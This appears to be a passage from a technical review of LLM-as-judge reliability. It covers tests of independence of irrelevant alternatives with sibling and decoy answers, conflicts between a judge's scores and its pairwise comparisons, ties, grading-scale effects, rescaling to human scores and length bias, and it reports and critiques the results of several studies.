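Under IIA, δ is zero. It is positive if the sibling takes more of its votes from S₁ than the placebo does. If all the answers were equally good but the judge treated the siblings as one option, like the two Beethoven recordings in Debreu's example, the odds would double and δ would be log 2, or about 0.69.

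The placebo has to be about as strong as S₂, because a judge that sometimes answers at random can otherwise appear to break IIA. Suppose a judge picks at random 30% of the time and otherwise follows Luce's axiom, with T twice as strong as S₁. If the third answer is half as strong as S₁, the judge picks T 50% of the time and S₁ 30% of the time, so the odds of T over S₁ are 1.67. If the third answer is four times as strong as S₁, the judge picks T 30% of the time and S₁ 20% of the time, so the odds fall to 1.5. The random picks add the same amount to both answers' shares, which moves the odds closer to 1 when those shares are small. Bakshi and colleagues therefore used two placebos for each design, one drawn at random and one matched to S₂'s strength.

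With the matched placebo, the shift averaged +0.10 across the four judges (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). A sibling therefore raised the odds of the outsider over S₁ by about 11%, roughly a seventh of the way to full substitution on the log scale. The shift was positive in 51 of the 64 combinations of judge and design. It also averaged +0.10 with the random placebo, so unequal strength probably doesn't explain it. The researchers chose the matched placebos using scores from two of the judges, but the average shift was the same for the other two.

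When the researchers compared the odds separately on each prompt and then combined the results, the average shift fell to +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09.

| Judge | Pooled over prompts | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) | +0.12 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 (−0.03 to 0.16) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
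| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.06) |
| Average | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

### Why the pooled and within-prompt results differ

Pooling votes across prompts can create a shift even if the judge follows IIA on every prompt. Siblings tend to do well on the same prompts, so S₂ gets many of its votes on the prompts where S₁ would have received the most votes without S₂.

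For example, suppose T and U each have a strength of 2 on two prompts. The siblings each have a strength of 4 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. Under Luce's axiom, the judge picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total strength on the menu.

| Menu | First prompt | Second prompt | Average | Odds of T over S₁ in the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁, S₂, T | S₁ 0.40, T 0.20 | S₁ 0.25, T 0.50 | S₁ 0.325, T 0.350 | 1.08 |
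| S₁, U, T | S₁ 0.50, T 0.25 | S₁ 0.20, T 0.40 | S₁ 0.350, T 0.325 | 0.93 |

The odds of T over S₁ are 0.5 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, whichever menu the judge sees. But the odds computed from the averages rise from 0.93 to 1.08, so δ is +0.15. This shift is larger than the one in the experiment, although the judge in the example never breaks IIA.

The siblings in the experiment tended to succeed on the same prompts. Across prompts, the correlation between two models' win shares was 0.35 for different versions of the same model, 0.27 for different sizes of the same model, and 0.09 for unrelated models.

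Pooling may not have caused the whole effect. Each judge saw each menu only three times per prompt, so the within-prompt estimates are noisy, and the interval for their average includes values almost as high as the pooled shift. The fall in the average comes almost entirely from Gemini and Claude. The shifts for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek hardly changed, and both intervals stayed above zero. These two judges probably respond to near-copies on individual prompts, while the results for Gemini and Claude are unclear.

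Bakshi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with a parameter λ, which is 1 under IIA and below 1 if near-copies compete mainly with each other. On three-answer menus, λ was below 1 in seven of eight combinations of judge and sibling type, and five of the intervals excluded 1. The exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 with siblings of different sizes, where λ was 1.21 and the larger sibling took votes from the outsider. But this analysis gives each answering model one score for all prompts, so pooling the prompts could affect these results too.

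The pooled shift matters for a leaderboard that ranks models by how often a judge picks their answers from menus of several, because adding a new version of a model could lower the old version's rank relative to other labs' models. The within-prompt shift is the better test of whether a judge is consistent about particular answers. Neither shift tests regularity, which applies only when one menu contains the other.

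### Swapping the third answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how style distracts judges, but it includes a simpler test. The researchers took prompts with four answers each from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They had Llama 3 8B and 70B judge {A, B, C} and then {A, B, D}, with A and B in the same positions, and counted how often the preference between A and B reversed.

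| Judge | Reversals with the changed answer last | Reversals with the changed answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Tripathi and colleagues present these reversals as failures of IIA, but they don't report how often the preference reverses when the judge sees the same menu twice. If a judge ranks A above B with probability 0.95 on both menus, two independent verdicts disagree 9.5% of the time. At 0.90, they disagree 18% of the time. Random variation in a judge that follows IIA could therefore produce all four figures.

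This explanation fails if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same menu. But if A and B are nearly tied, even a small change in C's wording could reverse the verdict, so the study would still need a baseline.

Reversals were more common when the changed answer came first. Text before A and B may influence the judges more than text after them, or the judges may be less decisive about answers in later positions. The test also does not measure the direction of the effect, since C and D were not chosen for their similarity to A or B.

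### Adding labels to a decision model

The most thorough test of IIA in a language-based system used classification instead of grading. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports tests of Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before making 299,463 calls to the model. Most of the texts were requests to a bank or a digital assistant, and the options were labels for what the person wanted.

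For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the most probable wrong label, then added a third. The third label could be off-topic, random, similar to the correct label, similar to the wrong label, or a paraphrase of the wrong label. They measured the shifts only on the texts where both original labels had a reasonable chance, which were about a quarter of the total.

Jev can give different probabilities when it receives the same question twice, so some change in the log-odds would occur anyway. The researchers corrected for this by calculating

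y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2,

where ΔL is the change in log-odds when the third option joins the menu, and n₃ and n₂ are the differences between repeats of the same three-option and two-option questions. Random variation raises the average of ΔL² by the sum of the variances of the two measurements. A difference between two repeats has twice the variance of a single measurement, so half of each squared difference estimates the amount to subtract.

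After this correction, every kind of added label moved the odds, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 on the two main datasets (a shift of 0.20 to 0.52 in log odds). Even an off-topic label that received at most 0.1% of the probability had an effect. But adding one label to the banking questions, unless it was a paraphrase, changed the most likely option in only 5% to 6% of cases, compared with 1% when the researchers just repeated the question.

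The direction of the shifts supports the similarity effect. Adding a label similar to the wrong one moved the log-odds by 0.10 toward the correct label, whereas an attraction effect would have moved them toward the wrong one. However, Rajput and colleagues did not design the added labels to be worse than the wrong one in every respect, as a true decoy would be. They leave tests of true decoys, compromise and regularity to future work.

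The paraphrases test this more sharply. Under Luce's axiom, an equally strong copy of the wrong label takes probability from both original labels in proportion to their shares. Under elimination by aspects, Tversky's 1972 model in which people discard options that lack a desired feature, the copy takes probability only from the wrong label. The table shows average probabilities before and after the researchers added the paraphrase.

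| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | |
| Predicted by Luce's axiom | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Predicted by elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Observed | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The correct label lost almost nothing, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the votes for the wrong meaning, not the predicted half. The result still violates Luce's axiom, under which the paraphrase would have taken its 12.4% from the other two labels in proportion to their shares, lowering the correct label to about 0.575. Neither original label gained on average, so the averages show no sign of a regularity violation, although individual texts could still contain some.

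Two other models help explain the result. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then converts the scores to probabilities, so it should follow IIA almost by design. Its odds shifted by 0.01 to 0.03. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, had all the options in its prompt, and its odds shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. An AI judge that reads several answers together works more like the Qwen model, although Qwen3.5-4B-Base is a small base model and the comparison was exploratory.

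Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option also removed nearly all of the effect of the other options listed. But on this task, choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than having Jev choose from the list.

### Longer menus

Jev's odds shifted more as the number of options grew. With 255 options, mostly unrelated to the text, the typical shift was about 1.0 in log-odds, enough to move a probability of 0.70 down to 0.46 or up to 0.86.

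Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026, *Rigel-Ladon*) repeated the IIA test on Laya, a small open model that works in a similar way. They started with the correct option and one fixed rival, then added other options one at a time. The correct option's raw-score lead over this rival grew each time the number of options doubled, by 0.24 to 0.54 for the released model and 0.80 to 2.07 for a version they had trained further. The further-trained model divides raw scores by 5 before it calculates probabilities, so its reported log-odds rose by only 0.16 to 0.41 per doubling.

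Pairwise choices still predicted overall accuracy quite well. For one set of 12 options, the further-trained model picked the correct one 86.0% of the time, and the correct option won all 11 pairwise comparisons 82.8% of the time. Across the six tests, these two figures differed by at most 4.7 percentage points. But probabilities calculated from the pairs differed from the correct option's actual probability by 9 to 23 points on average. And in 22% to 38% of the model's errors on the full menu, the correct option had won every pairwise comparison. So the two accuracy figures can be similar even when many individual choices depend on the menu.

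The researchers did not control how similar the added options were to the first two, so the results don't show which effect was responsible. The results also come from one family of models and from texts that another language model wrote and labelled.

### Choices between investments

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B. The models chose between two investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both. Because it was worse than both, it gave the models no reason to favour either one, unlike a usual decoy.

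They scored each model with the index

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the log-odds between the two original portfolios. The index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. Average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, while every model scored at least 0.85 on transitivity.

In Buchanan and Foster's results, 11 of the 12 models did worse on reflexivity than on IIA, although the researchers call IIA the weakest of the six conditions they tested. Reflexivity requires a model to choose each of two identical portfolios equally often. Position bias was therefore a larger problem than IIA violations, but the researchers corrected for it when they measured IIA.

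The index also gives lower scores to models with strong preferences. If the probability of choosing a portfolio rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the odds increase tenfold and the index is 0.18, although the model's choices barely change. If it rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the index is 0.80. Differences in preference strength may therefore explain part of the range in scores. In the researchers' estimates, Gemma 4 31B responded most strongly to differences between portfolios and Llama 3.1 8B least. When only a model's choices are available, random variation in the estimated odds can lower the score further.

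The open models' failures are still real, because the researchers read these models' probabilities directly, which left no sampling noise. But a low score mainly shows that the strength of a preference depends on which other answers are offered. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences was fairly stable.

### How to test a judge with decoys

A decoy test with real answers could start from two answers, A and B, that the judge finds about equally good. The evaluator could make a decoy for each by adding a mistake to a copy of it. The judge should nearly always prefer each original to its own decoy, but should prefer it less consistently to the other answer's decoy. A decoy that nearly always loses to both originals is just a weak answer.

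Comparing the menu with A's decoy to the menu with B's decoy would then provide a built-in placebo, because both menus contain three answers, one of them a damaged copy. Under IIA, the odds of choosing A over B are the same on both menus, while an attraction effect raises them when A's decoy is present. The decoys should be about equally strong, for the same reason that Bakshi and colleagues matched their placebos. They should also be weak enough to get few votes, because a popular decoy would take votes from its original and could hide the attraction effect.

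Each menu of three answers has six possible orders, and the test should use all of them equally. Using only three rotations puts every answer in every position once, but it doesn't balance which of two answers comes first. In the rotations ABC, BCA and CAB, A comes before B twice and after it once. This imbalance matters less when both menus share it, as in the experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, but it could distort a comparison between a menu of three and a pair.

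The test also has to present each menu to the judge many times. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in A's probability from 0.50 to 0.55, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 1,560 independent verdicts on each menu. Reading the judge's probabilities directly would avoid most of this repetition, provided that the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first.

An evaluator with too few verdicts to analyse each prompt separately can still test regularity by averaging over prompts. Averaging can create a false violation of IIA but not of regularity, because if adding the decoy doesn't raise A's probability on any prompt, it can't raise the average. A reliable rise in the average would show that the judge breaks regularity on at least some prompts. If the average doesn't rise, the judge may still break regularity, because losses on some prompts could cancel gains on others.

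## Do a judge's scores agree with its comparisons?

An evaluator can rule out the influence of other answers by showing the judge one answer at a time and asking for a score. Fixed scores also can't form cycles. But in the tests below, the same judge's scores and comparisons conflict on 15% to 80% of pairs, depending on the judge, the similarity of the answers and what counts as a conflict. Ties probably cause many of these conflicts, because judges give many answers the same score.

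### Four meanings of a calibrated scale

People use the word "calibrated" for at least four properties of a judge's scores:

- The order of the scores matches the judge's comparisons, so the answer with the higher score wins.
- Equal gaps in score mean equal odds of winning, so a 5 beats a 4 as often as a 3 beats a 2.
- The scores match human scores, so a 4 from the judge means the same as a 4 from a person.
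- The scores survive a change of scale, so an answer that gets 4 out of 5 also gets about 80 out of 100.

A judge can have some of these properties without the others. If its scores are always one point below people's, they may still match its comparisons perfectly. If it prefers responses it scored 5 to those it scored 4 in 90% of comparisons, but 3s to 2s in only 60%, its scores and comparisons agree on the order, but equal gaps in score don't mean equal odds of being preferred.

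Equal gaps between scores matter whenever an evaluator averages scores over prompts, because the average treats a rise from 2 to 3 the same as a rise from 4 to 5. None of the studies in this section tests this directly. An evaluator could test it by collecting pairs of answers scored one point apart and checking whether the higher-scoring answer wins equally often at the bottom and the top of the scale.

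### Why fixed scores cannot form a cycle

If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. Equal scores are transitive too, so scoring also avoids the intransitive ties of pairwise judging. This doesn't show that the judge is good, because a judge that gave each answer a fixed random score would produce no cycles either.

If the judge scores the answers afresh for every comparison, its preferences can again form a cycle. Suppose that on a nine-point scale it gives A a score of 2, 4 or 9, B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and C a score of 3, 5 or 7, each with probability 1/3. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. This violates WST, even though all three answers' scores average 5.

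The price of fixed scores is ties. With five grades and six answers, at least two answers must get the same grade. If q₁ to q₅ are the shares of answers that get each grade, two answers picked at random tie with probability

q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + q₄² + q₅².

Two randomly chosen answers have a 20% chance of getting the same grade if the judge uses all five grades equally often. If it gives 10% of answers a 3, 60% a 4 and 30% a 5, the chance is 46%. Rounding can also give close answers different grades and more distant answers the same grade. For example, answers worth 3.4 and 3.6 get a 3 and a 4, while answers worth 3.6 and 4.4 both get a 4.

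### Scores bunch near the top

Real judges use their scales very unevenly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score one preferred and one rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 70B, a model trained specifically for judging, gave even the rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10.

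The researchers reported how often the preferred answer scored higher and how often it scored at least as high. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
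| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for all three judges, but it only helps if the judge can tell the answers apart. Llama's correct orders rose by 11.1 percentage points and its wrong ones by 4.3. InternLM's correct orders rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8, which is no better than breaking the ties at random.

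The scores also changed between runs. When the judges scored each answer ten times at temperature 0.7, even the most stable judges gave their most common score for an answer only 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50% of the time. When most answers get one of two or three grades, a one-grade change can easily reverse the order of two answers.

### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

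Two answers with the same score may still have different probabilities behind it. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to the grades 3, 4 and 5:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Answer B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |

The judge's most likely score is 4 for both answers, but B's probability-weighted average is half a point higher. If the judge also prefers B in a direct comparison, using the average removes the disagreement between its scores and its comparison.

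Wang and colleagues' study of judgment distributions shows that such differences are usually informative. On the RewardBench pairs where the most likely scores tied, the answer with the higher average score was the one people preferred 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. Over all pairs, counting a tie as half correct, using the average instead of the most likely score raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

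Ties account for nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o's tied pairs are 17% of the total, and getting 72% of them right instead of 50% adds about 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

Using a longer scale doesn't work as well as averaging. On a 99-point scale instead of a nine-point one, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often (20% of pairs), and their accuracy fell by 2.3 points. This may be because models favour round numbers. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

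Averaging helps less when the judge explains itself before scoring. With explanations, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.3 points instead of 4.0.

### Conflicts between scores and comparisons

The TrustJudge study, by a different team also cited as Wang and colleagues, uses averaging to bring scores into line with comparisons. It counts a pair of answers as inconsistent in either of two cases:

- One answer has a higher score but does not win the comparison.
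- The two answers have equal scores but one of them wins the comparison.

A tie in only one of the two formats therefore counts as a conflict. The researchers tested this on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. In TrustJudge, the judge scores answers on a 100-point scale. The method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original five-point scale. The table compares TrustJudge with ordinary five-point scores and with G-Eval, an earlier method that also weights scores by their probabilities but doesn't make the probabilities add up to one.

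| Judge | Ordinary scores | G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.32% to 14.89%, but G-Eval had already achieved about 90% of that reduction. Across the four judges, G-Eval's share of the reduction ranged from 74% to 95%.

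The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time. For Llama-3.1-70B, averaging on the five-point scale reduced conflicts to 17.08%. Moving to 100 points raised them slightly to 17.94%, though it helped the other three judges in this test. Since 17.94% is still above the main result of 14.89%, the latter may also reflect TrustJudge's new way of combining the two orders in comparisons.

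The printed formula for the average appears to be wrong. It applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, which pulls every score towards the middle of the scale. On a five-point scale, an answer certain to get a 5 would score about 3.5. The text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which would give the ordinary average, so the mistake may be only in the formula.

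The conflict rate mixes real contradictions with differences in how often the two formats produce ties. If scores tie on 30% of pairs and comparisons on 10%, at least 20% of pairs will conflict, even if the higher-scoring answer never loses. Averaging nearly eliminates tied scores, but then almost every tied comparison becomes a conflict. TrustJudge therefore lets the evaluator treat small score differences as ties and recommends a small tolerance.

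Finer scores also helped when the researchers used them to choose training data. Llama-3.1-8B won 20.93% of its AlpacaEval comparisons when trained on preferences from ordinary five-point scores, and 24.16% when trained on preferences from TrustJudge's scores. Qwen2.5-7B won 15.09% and 18.76%, respectively. The paper's results show that training with TrustJudge's scores raised the two models' win rates by 16.21 and 10.69 points over the same models before any preference training, though its text describes these as gains over the five-point scores.

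### Scores and comparisons in Sage

Feng and colleagues ran a similar check on the easy and hard answer sets of their Sage test. Each judge scored every answer twice, and the researchers averaged the two scores. A pair was consistent if the answer with the higher average also won the comparison.

| Judge | Consistent pairs, easy set | Consistent pairs, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% |
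| GPT-4o-mini | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 53.1% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.2% | 38.4% |

GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent of the 13 judges on both sets. Feng and colleagues blame the disagreements on a poorly calibrated internal scale, which the judge has to rely on when it scores an answer on its own.

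Ties probably explain much of the low consistency. On the hard set, each of the 13 judges was consistent on fewer than half of the pairs, even though scores and comparisons would agree half the time if coin flips decided both the order of the scores and the comparison. A pair with equal scores can't count as consistent, because neither answer has the higher score. If GPT-5-Chat's scores tied on 45% of the hard pairs and matched its comparisons on 75% of the rest, its rate would be 41%, close to the observed figure.

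Ties would also explain some odd results. Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate on the easy set was 78.5% for factual questions but only 34.4% for safety questions, where several models may have given similar refusals and received the same high score. Llama-3.1-8B did better than Gemini on the hard set, even though its comparisons depended on the order of the answers more than twice as often as Gemini's, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean a better judge.

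### Are scores harder to distract?

When the two formats disagree, the comparison isn't always more reliable. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether changes in style could mislead four judges: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 with 3 and 72 billion parameters. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite the one the judge had ranked lower. The rewrite made the answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and they told o3-mini not to change the facts or correct any errors.

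The judges then preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons, but in only about 9% when they scored the answers separately. The results were similar for all three styles and all four judges. Some rewrites may have improved the answers in other ways, and a neutral rewrite would have shown how often that happened. But such improvements alone wouldn't explain the gap between comparisons and separate scores.

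A second experiment used pairs of answers of equal quality. The judges had to assess only whether each answer followed three formatting instructions, and a program confirmed that both did.

| Judge | Tied comparisons | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |

Coarse scores could produce much of this difference. Suppose assertive wording adds a tenth of a grade to the judge's opinion of an answer. That would decide every comparison between two otherwise equal answers. But it would change a whole-number score for only about one answer in ten, those already within a tenth of a grade of the next score.

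The researchers describe their scores as probability-weighted averages, which would rarely be exactly equal. They may have rounded the averages, or the judges may have put nearly all the probability on one grade. Either way, the scores were coarse, and this could also have lowered the 9% figure, because a rewrite that only makes the two scores equal does not count as a reversal.

Coarseness doesn't explain a third result. The researchers compared an answer that followed all the instructions with an assertive one that broke one, two or three of them. In comparisons, the two larger judges often chose the assertive answer, especially when it broke only one or two instructions. Their scores remained about as accurate as before. A tie did not count as correct, so the scores must have reflected the broken instructions. Assertive wording therefore seems to affect comparisons more than scores. But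 the experiment tested only one style, and the instructions were formatting rules, which are unusually easy to check without a second answer.

Distraction can also affect rankings. Making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive moved those models sharply up a ranking based on comparisons. The changes were smaller in a ranking based on scores.

### Changing the scale

If a judge's assessment of each answer were stable, its score out of 5 would convert directly into its score out of 100. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026) with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model scored the items in six test sets on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100.

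The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if the sets order the items differently or if one set is consistently higher. After conversion to a common range, agreement across the three scales averaged 0.96 on moral choices and 0.95 on toxic language, but only 0.74 on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. Mistral 7B had the lowest agreement on MT-Bench, at 0.48.

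Some of this disagreement would have occurred without any change of scale, because the models ran at temperature 1 and the scores that Girrbach and colleagues collected varied between runs even on a single scale. Measuring the effect of scale alone would require a baseline of repeated scores on the same scale.

Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on all three scales. The table compares their average scores with the models' averages.

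| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, which gave the best agreement overall and in four of the six test sets (all but sentence similarity and MT-Bench). Each test set contributed only 25 items, so the best scale for any one of them is uncertain. The differences are small in absolute terms, with an average gap between the models and the students of 11.1% of the scale's length on 0–5 and 12.2% on 0–10.

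The experiment tested different ranges of numbers. Models and students could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the result also doesn't show that five coarse grades are better than 100 fine ones.

The overall figures overstate how well the judges grade open-ended answers. Intraclass correlation rises when the items differ widely, as they do when six very different tasks are combined. On summaries and MT-Bench, the judges' agreement with people was below 0.6 on every scale.

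### Prediction sets for scores

Gupta and Kumar use a prediction set to express the distance between a judge's score and the human score. The set is a range of grades designed to contain the average human score, rounded to a whole number, at least 90% of the time. They took half of their scored summaries and found the smallest q for which the judge's score was within q of the human score on about 90% of them. For each summary in the other half, the set contains every grade within q of the judge's score. If q is 1 and the judge gives a 3, the set is 2, 3 and 4.

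The table gives the average number of grades in each set, out of a possible five.

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |

For fluency and factual consistency, the sets contain nearly the whole scale, so we can infer almost nothing about the human score from the judge's score. Even for relevance, the human score could typically be any of three grades.

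Gupta and Kumar also recommend accepting an individual score if its set has one or two grades and considering a human check if it has all five. But for a given judge and criterion, q is the same for every summary, so the size of the set depends only on how close the score is to an end of the scale. With q equal to 1, a score of 3 gives three grades and a score of 5 gives two. The rule would therefore accept top marks but not middling ones, even though judges tend to give high scores too freely.

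The evidence for the rule is a correlation of 0.58 between set size and the judge's error. That correlation combines all four criteria, some of which have both larger sets and larger errors. Within a single criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for factual consistency, about 0.15 for coherence and fluency, and zero for relevance. The 90% guarantee is an average over all summaries, so the sets may be too narrow for difficult ones.

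### Rescaling to human scores

A judge can be reliable even if its prediction sets are wide. If a judge always scored answers two points lower than people did, its error would be 2 on every answer, but adding two points would correct all its scores. An evaluator can look for such corrections by collecting human scores for a sample of answers, often called anchors, and fitting a rule that converts the judge's scores into human ones.

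If this kind of conversion always keeps higher scores higher, it can't change the order of the answers, so it can't resolve a conflict between the scores and the judge's comparisons. It also can't separate tied answers, because two answers with a 4 receive the same new score.

It also can't add information that the judge's scores lack. Let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores, and let σ_J and σ_H be their standard deviations. The straight line that best predicts the human scores is

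predicted score = human average + r × (σ_H / σ_J) × (judge's score − judge's average).

When r is close to zero, this line moves nearly every score to the human average. The errors become smaller, but the new scores barely distinguish good answers from bad ones.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a comparison of human and AI scores for health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. At first, the scores from three open models had, on average, only 32% of the spread of the human scores, and their correlation with the human scores was 0.08. Further training on human scores increased the spread to 107% of the human spread, but raised the correlation only to 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in human scores.

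Anchors in the prompt worked slightly better. Mukherjee and colleagues showed one trained model a few examples with human scores before it scored each answer, and its correlation reached 0.18. This is still low, and the result may not generalise to other models.

Judges agreed with people much more on a criterion with a checkable answer. On a second set of questions, about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, raters assessed whether each answer met the task's requirements. The correlation between five judges and individual human raters was 0.42 on this criterion, compared with 0.47 between human raters. For whether the language was acceptable, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.36. Rescaling is therefore more useful for the first criterion, where the judges already agree with people on the order of the answers almost as much as people agree with each other.

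## Does consistency make a judge right?

A judge can pass every test described so far without considering the quality of the answers. Failing a test is more informative, because if the answers have a true order, contradictory verdicts can't all be correct.

### A judge that only measures length

Suppose a judge always prefers the longer of two answers. It never forms a cycle, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is longer than C. It gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first, and a third answer never changes its preference between two others. If it scores each answer by its word count, its scores always agree with its comparisons.

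A less rigid version satisfies even the product rule. Suppose the judge picks each answer with a probability proportional to its length, and A, B and C have 300, 200 and 100 words. The odds are 1.5 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Since 1.5 × 2 = 3, they fit the Bradley–Terry model. When the judge chooses among all three, it picks them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The odds between each pair stay the same, so IIA and regularity also hold.

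Some real judges lean towards longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, one answer was a truncated copy of the other, and all five models chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Soumik takes this as evidence that the judges respond to more than length. The evidence is convincing for Claude, which leaned towards shorter answers in the first test, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would also have chosen the complete one every time.

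*Reliability without Validity* found almost no preference for longer answers in 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length never exceeded 0.011, which is surprisingly low. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The 21 judges matched 79% to 85% of the human votes, so if length helped predict those votes, even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate with it.

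Surface features can also inflate a judge's accuracy on a benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer on RewardBench is right 59.7% of the time. The judges in *Reliability without Validity* scored 83% to 96% on the same benchmark, so they use more than length.

### Stable verdicts that miss real changes

Chen and colleagues also tested whether seven judges noticed when a scientific claim went further than its evidence. They made small edits, some of which changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Others made the claim broader or stronger, for example by extending a result from one basin to all basins or by removing the word "may". Three people labelled every edit, and the researchers kept those where the majority confirmed the intended effect.

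The judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, detecting 56% of the meaningful edits, while Llama 4 Scout detected only 9%. The 94.5% is partly by design, because the researchers set each judge's cutoff to keep at least 90% of its verdicts unchanged after harmless edits. A looser cutoff would have detected more meaningful edits but produced more false alarms.

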